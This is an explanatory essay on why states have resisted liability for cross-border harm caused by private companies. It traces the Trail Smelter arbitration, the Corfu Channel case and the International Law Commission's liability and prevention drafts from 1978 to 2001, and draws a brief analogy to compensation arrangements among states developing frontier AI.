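# Why states have resisted liability for cross-border harm from private activities, and what this predicts for AI

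## When a state owes compensation for harm done by a private company

When a factory or mine in one country harms people in another, the victims can usually try to sue the company. International law governs whether they or their government can also claim compensation from the company's home state. A state owes compensation if it broke an obligation of its own, for instance by failing to supervise a dangerous plant. Governments have rarely accepted that a state owes anything for an accident that happened despite proper supervision. The International Law Commission (ILC), the UN body of legal experts that drafts rules of international law for governments to consider, worked on this second situation from 1978 to 2006 but never persuaded governments to accept a general duty to pay. The same problem would arise if the states developing frontier AI (the most capable AI systems) offered to compensate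 other states for accidents in return for a promise not to develop it themselves.

Lawyers use "state of origin" for the state where the harmful activity takes place, or which has jurisdiction or control over it, and "affected state" for the state where people suffer the harm.

### Whose conduct counts

Any claim against a state begins with attribution, the rules for deciding whose acts count as acts of the state. Under the standard account, the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), a state commits a wrongful act when an act or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. State responsibility is what the state then owes, including reparation for the injury. Conduct is normally attributable only if it comes from an organ of government, or from people acting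 on the government's instructions or under its direction or control. A company's conduct is not attributable to a state just because the company is incorporated there.

A state is not automatically responsible for what its nationals and registered companies do, though in theory the rule could have made it so. The Commission's commentary justifies the narrower rule on the grounds that it limits responsibility to what the state does as an organisation and respects the autonomy of people who act on their own account.

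Even when a state owns a company, the company's conduct is usually not attributed to it. The commentary cites a claim against Iran over property that a state-owned oil company had seized. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct it. State funding is not enough either. In 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, held that heavy American funding of the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, did not make all their conduct attributable to the United States. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the particular operations. A company that merely holds a government licence and some government contracts has much weaker ties to the state than the contras had to the United States.

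But a state can promise more than the default rules require. According to the commentary, a state is not responsible for conduct outside the rules of attribution "in the absence of a specific undertaking or guarantee". Governments have since seldom been willing to give one.

### Two routes to a claim

Without such a promise, a claim against the state of origin can take one of two routes. The first is to rely on the government's own failings. The Commission gives the example of a crowd seizing an embassy. The host state is not responsible for the crowd's acts, but it is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it. For hazardous industry, the usual standard is due diligence, which is the care one can reasonably expect of a government, with no guarantee of the result. In the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of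 Justice* (2025), on climate change, the judges treated due diligence as the required standard under the general duty to prevent significant environmental harm, and a state's capabilities as a key factor in how much care it owes. According to a law firm's note on the opinion, Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025), a state may therefore breach its obligations by regulating private actors inadequately.

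The second route is state liability, a duty to compensate for harm even though the state broke no obligation. English speakers use "responsibility" and "liability" almost interchangeably, but the International Law Commission (ILC) distinguishes them. Magraw (1986), in *Transboundary Harm*, explained that in the ILC's usage, liability can arise whether or not the underlying act was lawful, while responsibility can arise only from an unlawful one. A lawful act can logically create a duty to pay. The ILC gave the example of a government that lawfully takes property for a public purpose and must compensate the owner, so that only a refusal to pay would be wrongful. State liability therefore requires a rule that creates the duty to pay, and the 2001 articles on responsibility leave open whether one exists for harm across borders.

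Strict liability is liability that does not depend on proof of fault. People often confuse it with state liability, but it can apply to companies as well as governments. A treaty that makes companies strictly liable does not, by itself, make any state pay.

A hypothetical accident shows the difference. A company stores solvent beside a river, a few kilometres upstream of a border. The government there studied the risk to the neighbouring country before licensing the site, inspected the tanks every year, and made the company repair every defect the inspectors found. Then a tank splits along a weld that had a flaw no available test could have detected. The spill closes a town's waterworks across the border and causes $50 million in damage. The company's insurance and assets total $20 million.

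Under the rules of state responsibility, the government owes nothing, because the spill was not its conduct and its own conduct was careful. If the company is strictly liable, the town can recover $20 million without proving carelessness, but the company and its insurance can pay no more than that. A rule of state liability could make the government pay the full $50 million. Under a narrower rule of residual state liability, the government would pay only the $30 million that the company and its insurance do not cover. If an inspector had reported the weld and the ministry had ignored the report, the government would have failed in due diligence and would owe reparation under the ordinary rules.

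The hard case is harm that occurs despite careful regulation. In its commentary to the *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006), the International Law Commission acknowledged that accidents may cause serious loss abroad even when a state has fully complied with its duties of prevention. A claim that the state breached those duties also requires different evidence from a claim that it is liable regardless of fault. To show a breach, the claimant has to establish what foreign officials knew and what they did about it, and most of the relevant papers will be in those officials' files. If liability doesn't depend on fault, the claimant needs to prove only what caused the harm and how much it cost.

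That problem of proof was central to the Corfu Channel case, in which the International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) settled responsibility and left the amount of compensation for later. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and forty-five officers and sailors died, according to the court's summary. Nobody could establish who had laid the mines. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the judges inferred from circumstantial evidence that no one could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge. Albania therefore had a duty to warn the ships, and it was responsible for failing to do so. The passage reproduced in *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016), from IILJ, a law institute at New York University, bases that duty partly on every state's obligation not to knowingly allow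 its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. The case does not support making a state pay for something it neither knew about nor could have discovered.

### The Trail Smelter case

Lawyers arguing for wider state liability most often cite the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) reprints the arbitration agreement and both of the tribunal's decisions. A private firm, the Consolidated Mining and Smelting Company of Canada, had run the zinc and lead smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of the border, since 1906. In the mid-1920s the company built two 409-foot stacks and greatly increased production, and its sulphur emissions rose from about 4,700 tons a month in 1924 to nearly 10,000 in 1930. The fumes drifted down the Columbia River valley into Stevens County, Washington,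 where they damaged crops and timber.

The dispute was at first between private parties. A farmer named J. H. Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926. The company investigated, concluded that it was causing damage, and paid a number of farmers. In 1928 the residents formed an association whose members could not settle without the written consent of a majority of its board, and the individual settlements stopped.

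The American government had taken the matter up in 1927, and the next year both governments referred it to the International Joint Commission, a standing US-Canadian body whose reports did not bind them. The commission's *Injury to property in the State of Washington* (1931), the first official answer to the dispute, put all damage up to 1 January 1932 at $350,000. The commission refused to count local businesses' lost trade or the county's lost taxes, which it considered too remote. It recommended that the company pay for any later damage. If the company and a claimant could not agree on a sum, the two governments would set the amount the company had to pay.

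The United States complained in 1933 that damage was continuing, and negotiations led to a convention in April 1935. Under Article I, the Canadian government would "cause to be paid" the $350,000, without specifying whose money it would be. The two governments also created a three-member tribunal to decide whether the smelter had done damage since the start of 1932, what indemnity was due, whether the smelter had to stop, and how it should operate from then on. Both agreed to carry out the tribunal's decisions. When the arbitrators first met, in 1937, Canada had already agreed to answer for the company's fumes, but the amount was still undecided.

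In 1938 the Trail Smelter tribunal awarded the United States only $78,000 for the period up to October 1937, with $62,000 for cleared land and $16,000 for timber land. It rejected the claims for livestock, town property and business losses. The United States had also claimed for a violation of its sovereignty, but the only loss it listed for this was the cost of its own investigations. The tribunal refused to award that cost and found it unnecessary to decide whether the fumes had violated American sovereignty independently of the convention between the two countries. It came little closer than this to considering whether Canada would have owed compensation if it had never signed the convention.

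In a famous passage of its second decision, in March 1941, the tribunal held that under international law no state has the right to use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, when the case is serious and the evidence "clear and convincing". It added that Canada was "responsible in international law for the conduct of the Trail Smelter".

The arbitrators then set detailed rules for running the plant. Their technical consultants had spent three years studying the valley's air with balloons, aircraft and sulphur dioxide recorders. Based on this work, the tribunal capped the smelter's hourly sulphur emissions at between zero and 11 tons, depending on the season, time of day, wind and turbulence. If the recorder at Columbia Gardens, between the smelter and the border, showed 0.3 parts per million for forty minutes in the growing season and the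 wind was unfavourable, the company had to cut emissions by four tons an hour. In still air it had to shut down completely. The United States had proposed fixed payments whenever readings passed a set level, but the tribunal thought this would hamper the smelter unnecessarily.

There is a serious argument that this amounts to state liability. The tribunal held Canada responsible without asking whether any Canadian official had been careless. It also ruled that an indemnity would be due for future damage even if the smelter obeyed all the new limits, which looks very much like a duty to pay without a breach.

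The argument is weaker than it looks, mainly because Canada had consented in advance. The tribunal wrote in 1938 that Canada had "assumed by the Convention an international responsibility" for the damage. The ILC would later treat specific undertakings of this kind as an exception to the ordinary rules. The payments also didn't depend on the principle the tribunal announced in 1941. The two governments had agreed on the $350,000 themselves, the tribunal awarded the $78,000 in 1938, and in 1941 it found no new damage and awarded nothing. The indemnity for future damage was payable only if the two governments first made arrangements for handling claims.

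The principle also had little support in earlier international law. The arbitrators knew of no earlier international decision on air pollution, so they relied on US Supreme Court rulings in disputes between American states. They were entitled to do so because the convention told them to apply American law alongside international law, but this makes their reliance on those rulings less persuasive for anyone else. Trail also differed from an accident, because the smelter emitted its fumes daily for years after the company had accepted that they were doing harm. A government that permits a known and continuing nuisance is in a very different position from one that regulates carefully and is surprised by an accident caused by a bad weld.

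A duty of control does survive. The tribunal said Canada had a duty, apart from its promises in the convention, to ensure that the smelter's conduct was consistent with Canada's own obligations. Canada had not disputed the general principle that a state must protect other states from injurious acts by individuals within its jurisdiction. This is decent authority for the first route but poor authority for the second.

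### Stockholm and Rio

At the 1972 UN Conference on the Human Environment in Stockholm, governments treated preventing harm and paying for it as separate matters. Principle 21 of the declaration they adopted recognizes each state's sovereign right to exploit its own resources, along with its responsibility to ensure that activities within its jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond national jurisdiction. That wording clearly covers private activities, but the principle contains no rule on who pays if harm occurs.

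In Principle 22 of the 1972 Stockholm Declaration, governments promised only to cooperate in developing the law on liability and compensation for victims of cross-border environmental damage. They would have had little need to promise this if they had thought the Trail Smelter award already obliged them to pay.

States made much the same promise again in 1992, at the Rio conference on environment and development. The International Law Commission (ILC) describes Principle 13 of the Rio Declaration as reiterating Principle 22 of the 1972 Stockholm Declaration and stressing the need to develop national law on liability and compensation. By 1992, the ILC had been trying to write an international rule for fourteen years.

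## The International Law Commission's attempt at a liability rule, 1978 to 1997

The International Law Commission (ILC) took up liability because its articles on state responsibility dealt only with what a state owes after it breaks an obligation. Roberto Ago, the Italian lawyer who drafted the first of those articles, told his colleagues there was clear evidence that states could have obligations without any earlier wrongful act, according to the ILC's *Summary record of the 1735th meeting* (1982). In 1978 the ILC made such obligations a separate topic, under the title "International liability for injurious consequences arising out of acts not prohibited by international law". Robert Quentin-Baxter of New Zealand became its special rapporteur, the member who studies a topic and proposes drafts to the others.

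The ILC had a technical reason for keeping the two topics apart. It distinguishes primary rules, which set out what states must do, from secondary rules, which set out the consequences of failing to do it. Ago's articles contained only secondary rules. A duty to pay for a blameless accident needs a primary rule, because it doesn't follow from an earlier breach. Quentin-Baxter also wanted to include duties to prevent and reduce harm, which didn't belong in articles about the consequences of wrongdoing.

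The simplest primary rule would have made states strictly liable for harm across borders, but Quentin-Baxter did not want to build the whole draft on it. His successor Barboza's *Preliminary report on international liability for injurious consequences* (1985) explains that strict liability removed the duty of care, the element Quentin-Baxter cared about most. Lawyers also disagreed about whether strict liability had any basis in customary law, the rules that arise from what states consistently do and accept as binding. Quentin-Baxter started instead from the old maxim that you should use your own property so as not to injure another's. Hardly anyone disputes the maxim, but it doesn't settle who should pay for a particular spill, so he gave the two governments a procedure for working that out.

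A few ILC members opposed continuing work on the topic, as did a few governments in the Sixth Committee, the UN General Assembly's legal committee. Some of the ILC members complained that prevention had nothing to do with liability and wanted the General Assembly to confirm or reconsider the assignment. According to Barboza, a clear majority in both bodies supported the general approach, and developing countries in particular pressed for faster work.

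### Quentin-Baxter's outline of 1982

Quentin-Baxter presented his plan, which he called a schematic outline, in June 1982. The state of origin first had to tell the affected state what harm it foresaw and what it proposed to do about it. It could withhold details for reasons of national or industrial security, but it had to say so and still give a clear indication of the danger. If the affected state was not satisfied with what it was told, it could propose a joint inquiry by experts. The two states would share the cost equitably, and the report would not bind either of them.

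If the inquiry failed or either state rejected its findings, either could call for negotiations on a regime, meaning an agreed set of rules for that activity. The states might settle how to run and monitor the plant, whether the company or the state would pay first, whether to cap payments, and which court would hear claims.

Skipping these steps did not give the affected state a right to bring a claim. But if a state had withheld information, the affected state could rely freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, much as Britain had done against Albania in the Corfu Channel case.

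The rules on payment came last and applied only if harm occurred before the two states had agreed on what to do about it. The state of origin then had to make reparation, unless the states had "shared expectations" that harm of that kind would go uncompensated. Such expectations could come from their correspondence or, failing that, from standards and habits common to the two states, their region or the world. The amount depended partly on how reasonably each side had behaved. Negotiators could also draw on a list of seventeen factors, such as the probability and severity of the harm, the importance of the activity, and how far the affected state shared in its benefits.

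In the earlier example of the solvent tank, the careful government upstream would have started out owing reparation for the town's $50 million loss. But it could have replied that governments in the region had never paid for private companies' spills, so neither side had expected it to pay for this one. That would have been a strong reply because governments had so rarely paid, and a duty that depends on what states already expect does little to change what they do.

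Quentin-Baxter accepted that some harm would go uncompensated. He told the ILC that if pollution had been crossing a border for a long time, the state of origin might argue that the two states' expectations did not call for reparation. He was trying to move from fixed rules to an umbrella convention under which governments would balance their interests case by case. He still insisted on one firm obligation. A state that failed to make the reparation due would be committing a wrongful act.

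He also had a good argument for paying after accidents that nobody could have foreseen individually. Anyone who runs enough hazardous plants should expect an accident eventually, so people tend to feel that some reparation is due even if nobody was careless.

Like all ILC members, the first two to respond spoke as individual experts, not for their governments. Sompong Sucharitkul of Thailand endorsed the general approach but worried about factories that companies from developed countries build in developing ones. The host government might have little experience of the technology and few ways to evaluate its risks. He thought the government could be liable only if it had known, or ought to have known, of the consequences. S. P. Jagota of India welcomed the emphasis on prevention. He observed that the international community was "very reluctant" to accept the idea of paying compensation for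 the most dangerous activities.

### Barboza and liability for risk

Quentin-Baxter died in 1984, and the next year the ILC appointed Julio Barboza of Argentina to replace him. In his *First report on international liability for injurious consequences* (1986), Barboza looked for the legal basis of the duty to pay and found three in Quentin-Baxter's work. Reparation could count as a late form of prevention, or it could follow from the expectations that states had created in each other. If neither was enough, only strict liability remained. Quentin-Baxter had admitted this in 1982, writing that after everything else had failed there was "a commitment, in the nature of strict liability, to make good the loss".

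The international lawyer Günther Handl thought the outline had weakened this commitment too much. He argued that if the state of origin could negotiate over whether and how much to pay, it had only a "negotiable duty". Weakening the commitment had made the draft more acceptable to governments but removed much of what made liability useful. Barboza didn't really deny this, but replied that without a court or other body to settle disputes, negotiation was the only way to decide whether the harm was serious enough to count and how much to deduct for precautions taken.

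Barboza considered the duty to negotiate a real one. In the Lake Lanoux arbitration, a dispute between Spain and France over a French plan to divert water, the tribunal had said that a state could face sanctions for breaking off talks without justification, delaying abnormally or systematically refusing to consider the other side's interests. He therefore proposed deleting the clauses that denied the affected state a right of action when the state of origin skipped the early steps.

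He also noticed that the English and Spanish texts of the outline might differ in meaning. Under the English text, the state of origin could avoid payment if someone established that reparation was contrary to shared expectations. The Spanish text could be read to require an express record of this, which would almost never exist, so reparation would almost always be due.

By 1990 Barboza had a nearly complete set of articles and had dropped shared expectations, which had found no support in the ILC. Article 21 of his *Sixth report on international liability for injurious consequences* (1990) required the state of origin to negotiate the legal consequences of the harm, "bearing in mind that the harm must, in principle, be fully compensated". Article 23 allowed the affected state to accept less if that was fair, for instance because it had been benefiting from the activity without charge. A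 state of origin that had neglected its duties of prevention could not ask for this reduction. That was the only penalty for the neglect, because article 18 still gave the affected state no right to sue over it.

This was better for the town downstream than the 1982 outline, because negotiations would have started from $50 million and its government would have had to agree to any discount. Barboza compared the articles to an acrobat's safety net, since they would apply if an accident happened before the states had made their own rules.

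Barboza had two reasons for making the state pay. He argued that victims who could claim only from the company would have to sue it abroad, with no guarantee of prompt or adequate payment, and that private lawsuits alone would not push governments to prevent accidents. He stood by both arguments but now added a second route for victims who preferred to sue. Governments would have to open their courts to foreign claimants, and a state of origin could not plead immunity to stop a case. Claimants could not use both routes for the same claim.

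Barboza himself later pointed out the weakness of this arrangement in his *Twelfth report on international liability for injurious consequences* (1996). He wrote that a government may be very reluctant to press a diplomatic claim if it knows its citizens can go to court. The state would then be liable in principle, but the companies would face most of the claims.

Another hint of this shift came in 1990. One version of the article on reparation required the state of origin to "make reparation". Barboza suggested an alternative that required it to "ensure that" compensation was made, which a government can do by passing a law that makes companies pay.

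Barboza's *Tenth report on international liability for injurious consequences* (1994) completed the shift from state to operator liability by proposing that the operator, meaning whoever ran the activity, be strictly liable for all compensation. The state would answer only for breaching its own duties of prevention. These duties had become binding, because the ILC had rejected the idea that a state could ignore them without legal consequences. According to Barboza, a state that breached them would have to end the breach, offer the other state satisfaction (an apology, for example) and guarantee not to repeat it, but it would not have to compensate the victims.

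Suppose the ministry upstream had ignored an inspector's warning about the faulty weld, and so owed reparation under the ordinary rules. Oddly, the 1994 scheme, taken on its own terms, would still have let the town claim money only from the company, which had $20 million. Barboza put off deciding whether the state should cover the rest.

### Was liability a separate subject?

By this time some lawyers doubted that the ILC should have separated liability from responsibility. Alan Boyle, a British international lawyer, asked in the title of a 1990 article whether this was "a necessary distinction". The case against it is that if a state has a duty to take care that factories do not harm its neighbours, and it fails to take care, it is responsible in the ordinary way, even though nothing prohibits the factories themselves. A special category for "acts not prohibited" is then unnecessary, and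 may even do damage by suggesting that ordinary responsibility covers only prohibited activities.

The topic's title made it easy to confuse liability with state responsibility. Quentin-Baxter had to tell the Commission in 1982 that "acts not prohibited" meant acts "whether or not prohibited". In the same debate, Jagota thought liability was one kind of state responsibility.

Magraw's account of the ILC's usage, published four years before Boyle's article, suggests a reply to Boyle. Responsibility and liability overlap but are not the same, and the difference matters whenever a state has done everything it should. Barboza likewise argued in 1996 that if compensation followed only from a breach, victims would have to prove the breach, and they would get nothing when a dangerous but lawful activity caused harm despite proper care. Handl added that most national legal systems apply strict liability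 in some areas alongside liability for fault, so it would not be unusual for international law to have both.

But Handl also gave the critics some support. He argued that a state commits a wrongful act when it knowingly lets substantial pollution cross a border, and that most cross-border environmental damage is continuous pollution of this kind. If he was right, ordinary responsibility already covered most of the cases the new topic was meant to cover.

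The critics were largely right about prevention, because moving the duty to take care into a separate topic only made the consequences of a breach less clear. Their case was weaker for accidents that happen despite proper care, like the one in the tank example. Those accidents were the part of the topic that needed a new rule, and the ILC had made the least progress on them.

### The draft of 1996

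In May 1996 Barboza told the ILC that it had to choose whether to make the state liable, as in the 1982 outline, make the operator liable, as in his tenth report, or let the claimant decide between them, as in his sixth. He warned that unless it chose some form of liability without wrongdoing, it would be giving up the task the General Assembly had set.

A working group chaired by Barboza then put together a complete text of twenty-two articles. The International Law Commission's *Report of the Working Group on International Liability for Injurious Consequences* (1996) reproduces them with a commentary. The ILC's drafting committee never discussed the text as a whole, and the full membership had no time to debate it in detail. The working group proposed sending it to governments for comment, without committing the ILC to any of it.

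The articles covered activities that involve a risk of significant harm in another state. The risk could be a small chance of disaster or a large chance of less serious harm. "Significant" harm had to be more than detectable but did not need to be "serious" or "substantial". The group also added activities that cause such harm even though nobody could have known of the risk, but put this addition in square brackets because the members disagreed about it. The harm also had to result from the activity's physical consequences. This excluded losses from another state's monetary or economic policy, because including them would have made the topic unmanageable.

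Most of the articles dealt with prevention. A government had to authorise hazardous activities in advance, have the risk to other states assessed, notify those states, and consult them if they asked. It did not need their consent, and if the consultations failed, it could go ahead "at its own risk".

Article 5 set out the principle of liability, under which significant harm across a border "shall give rise to compensation or other relief". The commentary describes this as an obligation whenever such harm occurs. The working group's main argument for it was economic. Without compensation, a state could enjoy the benefits of an activity while shifting part of the cost to people abroad who gained nothing from it and had no say in whether it took place. Read alone, the article sounds like the rule the ILC had been looking for since 1978.

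Article 5 was weak because it applied only "in accordance with the present articles", and the working group expressly left open who was liable, on what basis, for which kinds of harm, and how much they had to pay. Victims could try to settle these questions in two ways. They could sue in the courts of the state of origin, which under article 20 could not treat them worse because they were foreigners or had suffered the harm abroad. Or their government could invoke article 21, which required the two states to negotiate the nature and extent of compensation if either requested it.

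The guiding principle for these negotiations was "that the victim of harm should not be left to bear the entire loss". In 1982 Quentin-Baxter had proposed that an innocent victim should not have to bear the loss, so far as this was consistent with his other principles. In 1990 Barboza had wanted full compensation in principle. By 1996 the word "entire" allowed part of the loss to stay with the victim, and the commentary accepts that compensation "may not always be full".

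Article 22 then listed ten factors for the negotiators to consider, including how well the state of origin had complied with its duties of prevention, how much each state benefited from the activity, whether the victims had already received compensation elsewhere, and what standards the affected state applied to similar activities at home. Several of these bring back the question of fault, because a careful government would argue that it should pay less. Yet liability without a breach makes a difference only for careful governments, since a careless one would already be liable for breaching its duties of prevention.

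In negotiations over the tank, the upstream government would show its inspection records and point out that the company had already paid the town $20 million. It could argue that the town was no longer bearing the entire loss, so the principle in article 21 was satisfied. The downstream government could call this unfair, and many people would agree. But nothing in the articles clearly contradicted the argument, and they provided for no court or arbitrator to settle the dispute.

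The working group acknowledged that its provisions on compensation were "very flexibly drafted" and "do not impose categorical obligations". It thought that a general rule of strict liability for every loss from lawful activities would be "difficult, if not impossible, to sustain".

The draft still contained some duties. A government that refused to meet the other side, or met it in bad faith, would have broken article 21. According to the commentary, article 7, on carrying out the articles in national law, also required each state to give foreign victims legal rights to a remedy. That duty was much more definite than anything in article 21, but it required the state to give victims access to a claim, not to pay them itself.

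Even the duties of prevention were weaker than article 4 suggests. That article required each state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent or minimise the risk, which the commentary treats as a duty of due diligence. But the commentary to article 22 says that the duties of prevention were not hard obligations, and that failing to fulfil them would not make a state responsible. This is hard to reconcile with Barboza's statement that same year that the ILC had categorically rejected soft duties of prevention.

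### What governments had claimed and paid

In 1984 many government representatives in the Sixth Committee thought that space law and the law of the sea provided a firm basis for a duty to prevent damage and then to compensate for it. But by Barboza's account, the part of the 1982 outline on paying for harm without a prior agreement caused the most difficulty in both the committee and the ILC.

Governments' actions after harm occurred are better evidence than their general support for the topic. The International Law Commission collected several incidents in its 1996 commentary. Canada's record is the most interesting because it was on both sides of such incidents.

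In 1972 a tanker unloading at a refinery at Cherry Point, Washington, spilled 12,000 gallons of crude oil, which fouled five miles of beach in British Columbia. Canada's foreign minister told parliament that under the Trail Smelter award a country must pay compensation when someone uses its territory to injure another country. He said Canada had accepted that responsibility for the smelter and expected the same principle to apply now. According to the ILC, Canada held the United States responsible whether or not it was at fault. But Canada's diplomatic note was more cautiously worded and asked for assurances of payment "by those legally responsible". The company offered to pay for the clean-up, so the American government never had to accept or reject the principle.

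A few years later Canada was the likely state of origin. A private company planned to look for oil in the Beaufort Sea, near Alaska, and had to post a bond to cover damage in the United States. The Canadian government agreed to pay for any damage that the bond did not cover. It thus accepted residual state liability for a private company's activity in advance. But it did so after negotiations and for one project and one neighbour, which is a much narrower commitment than accepting a general rule.

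The United States had been careful to avoid a precedent. After its nuclear test in the Marshall Islands in March 1954 injured Japanese fishermen and contaminated their catch, it paid Japan $2 million ex gratia, offering the money in a note "without reference to the question of legal liability". Ten years later Congress authorised $950,000 for the people of Rongelap Atoll, who had been exposed to fallout from the same test, and called this a "compassionate responsibility". The government had conducted the tests itself, so it could not have blamed a private operator.

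When the tanker *Juliana*, which flew the Liberian flag, broke apart off the Japanese coast in 1971, the Liberian government offered the fishermen 200 million yen, and they accepted. This is the best example in the collection of a government paying for private harm without an earlier promise or, it seems, any official accusation of wrongdoing, but a single payment is weak evidence of a legal duty.

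In 1948, an explosives factory in the Italian town of Arcisate blew up and damaged several Swiss communes. The Swiss government argued that Italy was liable because it had tolerated such a dangerous plant so close to the border. In 1986, a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel polluted the Rhine. By the ILC's account, Switzerland acknowledged responsibility for failing to regulate the industry with due diligence. In doing so, it accepted only the ordinary rules of state responsibility.

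The working group concluded cautiously that the trend towards compensation was "pragmatic rather than grounded in a consistent concept of liability". It thought the incidents and treaties supported a principle that serious harm should be compensated, but it meant this partly as a proposal for what the law ought to become. That seems about right, and perhaps a little generous. Governments paid when they had agreed to beforehand or when a payment helped to close a dispute, and the United States took care to prevent its payments from being used as the basis for a rule.

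### Prevention first, liability later

On 8 July 1992, the ILC decided to keep both prevention and remedies within the topic but to work on prevention first (reprinted in International Law Commission, 1995). It would turn to remedies, including compensation, only after finishing that part. It would also begin with activities that carry a foreseeable risk of harm, and leave for later those that cause harm without a foreseeable risk. The ILC justified this order as a prudent way to make progress on a subject whose exact scope it had still not settled after fourteen years.

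Dealing with prevention before liability mattered because prevention was easier to agree on. Governments already accepted that they had to take care, so the ILC could work out the details of authorisation, risk assessment and notification without asking anyone to pay for a blameless accident. It provisionally adopted prevention articles in 1994. In 1995 it added a general article on liability and compensation, but postponed full discussion of Barboza's tenth report, which proposed who should pay. The 1996 working group wrote a chapter on compensation mainly to give governments a complete text to comment on.

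In 1997 the ILC formally split the topic, as a new working group had recommended. The group found that the topic's scope and content were still unclear, partly because of conceptual difficulties and its uncertain relationship with state responsibility. It considered prevention and liability related but distinct. The ILC appointed Pemmaraju Sreenivasa Rao of India as special rapporteur for prevention alone, and this work led to the articles of 2001. It put off any decision on liability until it had heard more from governments.

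## The 2001 articles: a duty to prevent harm

The work went much faster once the ILC set liability aside. It adopted a first version of the prevention articles in 1998 and the final version, *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), three years later. The ILC designed the nineteen articles as a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements. But the General Assembly only took note of them, as Rao (now publishing as Pemmaraju) recalled in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023). The articles therefore bind governments only where the same duties appear in a treaty or in customary law.

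### Which activities the articles cover

Article 1 covers activities that international law does not prohibit and that involve a risk of causing significant harm across a border "through their physical consequences". Nearly every term in this test excludes some activities or harms.

Members of the International Law Commission were evenly split over whether to keep the words "not prohibited by international law". According to the Commission's *Summary record of the 2643rd meeting* (2000), Ian Brownlie of the United Kingdom thought they misled people into seeing a link with liability. Others wanted them as a dividing line between liability and state responsibility. The words stayed, and their practical effect is modest. A neighbouring government can insist on precautions at a plant without showing that the plant is illegal. Neglecting them does not make the plant illegal, but the state of origin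 may be responsible for its neglect. The 1996 commentary had denied this responsibility, so the 2001 text is stricter on this point.

A "risk" exists if a properly informed observer saw the danger or ought to have seen it, so a government can't escape its duties by not looking. If nobody could have known of the danger, the activity falls outside the articles even if it later does harm. An activity can also become risky later, as when an earthquake weakens a safe reservoir. In the earlier solvent tank example, no test could have found the flaw in the weld, but any engineer knows that tanks sometimes fail, so the articles would have covered the site.

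The threshold for "significant" harm is still above detectable and below serious. The harm must be a real detriment, for instance to health, industry or farming, and must be objectively measurable. The ILC accepted that the threshold involves a value judgement and can change as scientific knowledge improves or as people come to value a resource more.

The ILC's threshold depends on the probability of an accident and the size of the damage taken together. The articles therefore cover both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm, which a test based only on likelihood would miss. The commentary gives no formula, but multiplying probability by damage illustrates the idea. A one-in-two chance of $2 million in damage and a one-in-10,000 chance of $10 billion in damage both come to an average loss of $1 million.

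The articles do not cover a very low probability of harm that is significant but not disastrous, because the ILC did not want to impose these duties on virtually every activity. One member, Husain Al-Baharna of Bahrain, suggested replacing "disastrous" with "significant", which would have come close to doing that. The ILC kept "disastrous", but governments can still dispute which harms qualify. If engineers put the chance of solvent reaching the town's waterworks at one in 10,000 a year, the upstream government could argue that $50 million in damage is significant but not disastrous, so the articles do not apply.

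The harm must also occur in another state or in a place under that state's jurisdiction or control. The two states need not share a border. The articles protect other states' ships and platforms on the high seas (Institut de Droit International, 2023), but not the high seas themselves. Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration had covered areas beyond national jurisdiction, and Alain Pellet, the ILC's French member, regretted that the articles were narrower. In 2025 the Institut adopted a resolution on harm in those areas, but it is a private association of international lawyers and cannot bind governments.

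The words "physical consequences", carried over from the 1996 draft, mean that the harm has to follow from the physical nature of the activity. In the commentary's example of a weapons depot, an accidental explosion that wrecks houses across the border is a physical consequence of storing the weapons, but harm done when an army later fires them in a war is not. This requirement will matter for AI, since software can do damage abroad without anything physical crossing a border.

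The ILC decided not to list the activities it had in mind. New technology would soon have made any list out of date, and the danger usually depends more on where and how a company operates than on the type of plant.

### A plant from application to permit

Suppose the solvent company has not yet built its tanks beside the river. Under article 6, it needs the upstream government's permission before it builds them, and again before any major change, such as a large increase in capacity. Companies already operating when a state takes on these duties must also apply, though they may get time to comply. If the company breaks the terms of its permit, the government must act, if necessary by withdrawing the permit.

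Before deciding, the government needs an assessment of the harm the tanks could do across the border. The company would normally write it. The government has to appoint someone to evaluate it and is responsible for that person's conclusions. National law determines most of the assessment's contents, but the assessment must cover the possible effects on people, property and the environment in the other state.

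If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the upstream government must notify the downstream government and share the technical data and its analysis of them. As in the 1982 outline, it may withhold security and industrial secrets if it still describes the danger in general terms. It must then wait up to six months for a reply before deciding on the permit. Both governments must also inform the people likely to be affected and find out their views.

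Either government can then ask for consultations, and the two must agree on a time frame at the start. They look for precautions that both can accept, based on "an equitable balance of interests". Article 10 lists six factors for striking this balance, without ranking them. The downstream government might ask why the tanks cannot stand 20 kilometres from the river, or offer to help pay for a second containment wall. The upstream government might point to the jobs involved, and to the fact that its neighbour itself allows similar tanks with only one wall.

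Some governments feared that this bargaining would weaken the duty to take care. According to the International Law Commission, Rao replied in 2000 that the bargaining merely defined the duty in a mutually acceptable way and did not weaken it. That is hard to accept entirely, because according to the commentary, precautions should not cost so much that the activity stops being economically viable. A government could use this to justify leaving out the second wall, even if only that wall would reliably protect the town.

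### If the two governments disagree

As in the 1996 draft, the downstream government has no veto. If consultations fail, article 9 still lets the upstream government authorise construction of the tanks, provided it takes its neighbour's interests into account. The neighbour keeps any other rights it has under international law. If the upstream government had to wait for agreement, the downstream government could block the tanks by never agreeing. The ILC drew on the Lake Lanoux award, in which the tribunal had noted that an affected state might paralyse negotiations in bad faith.

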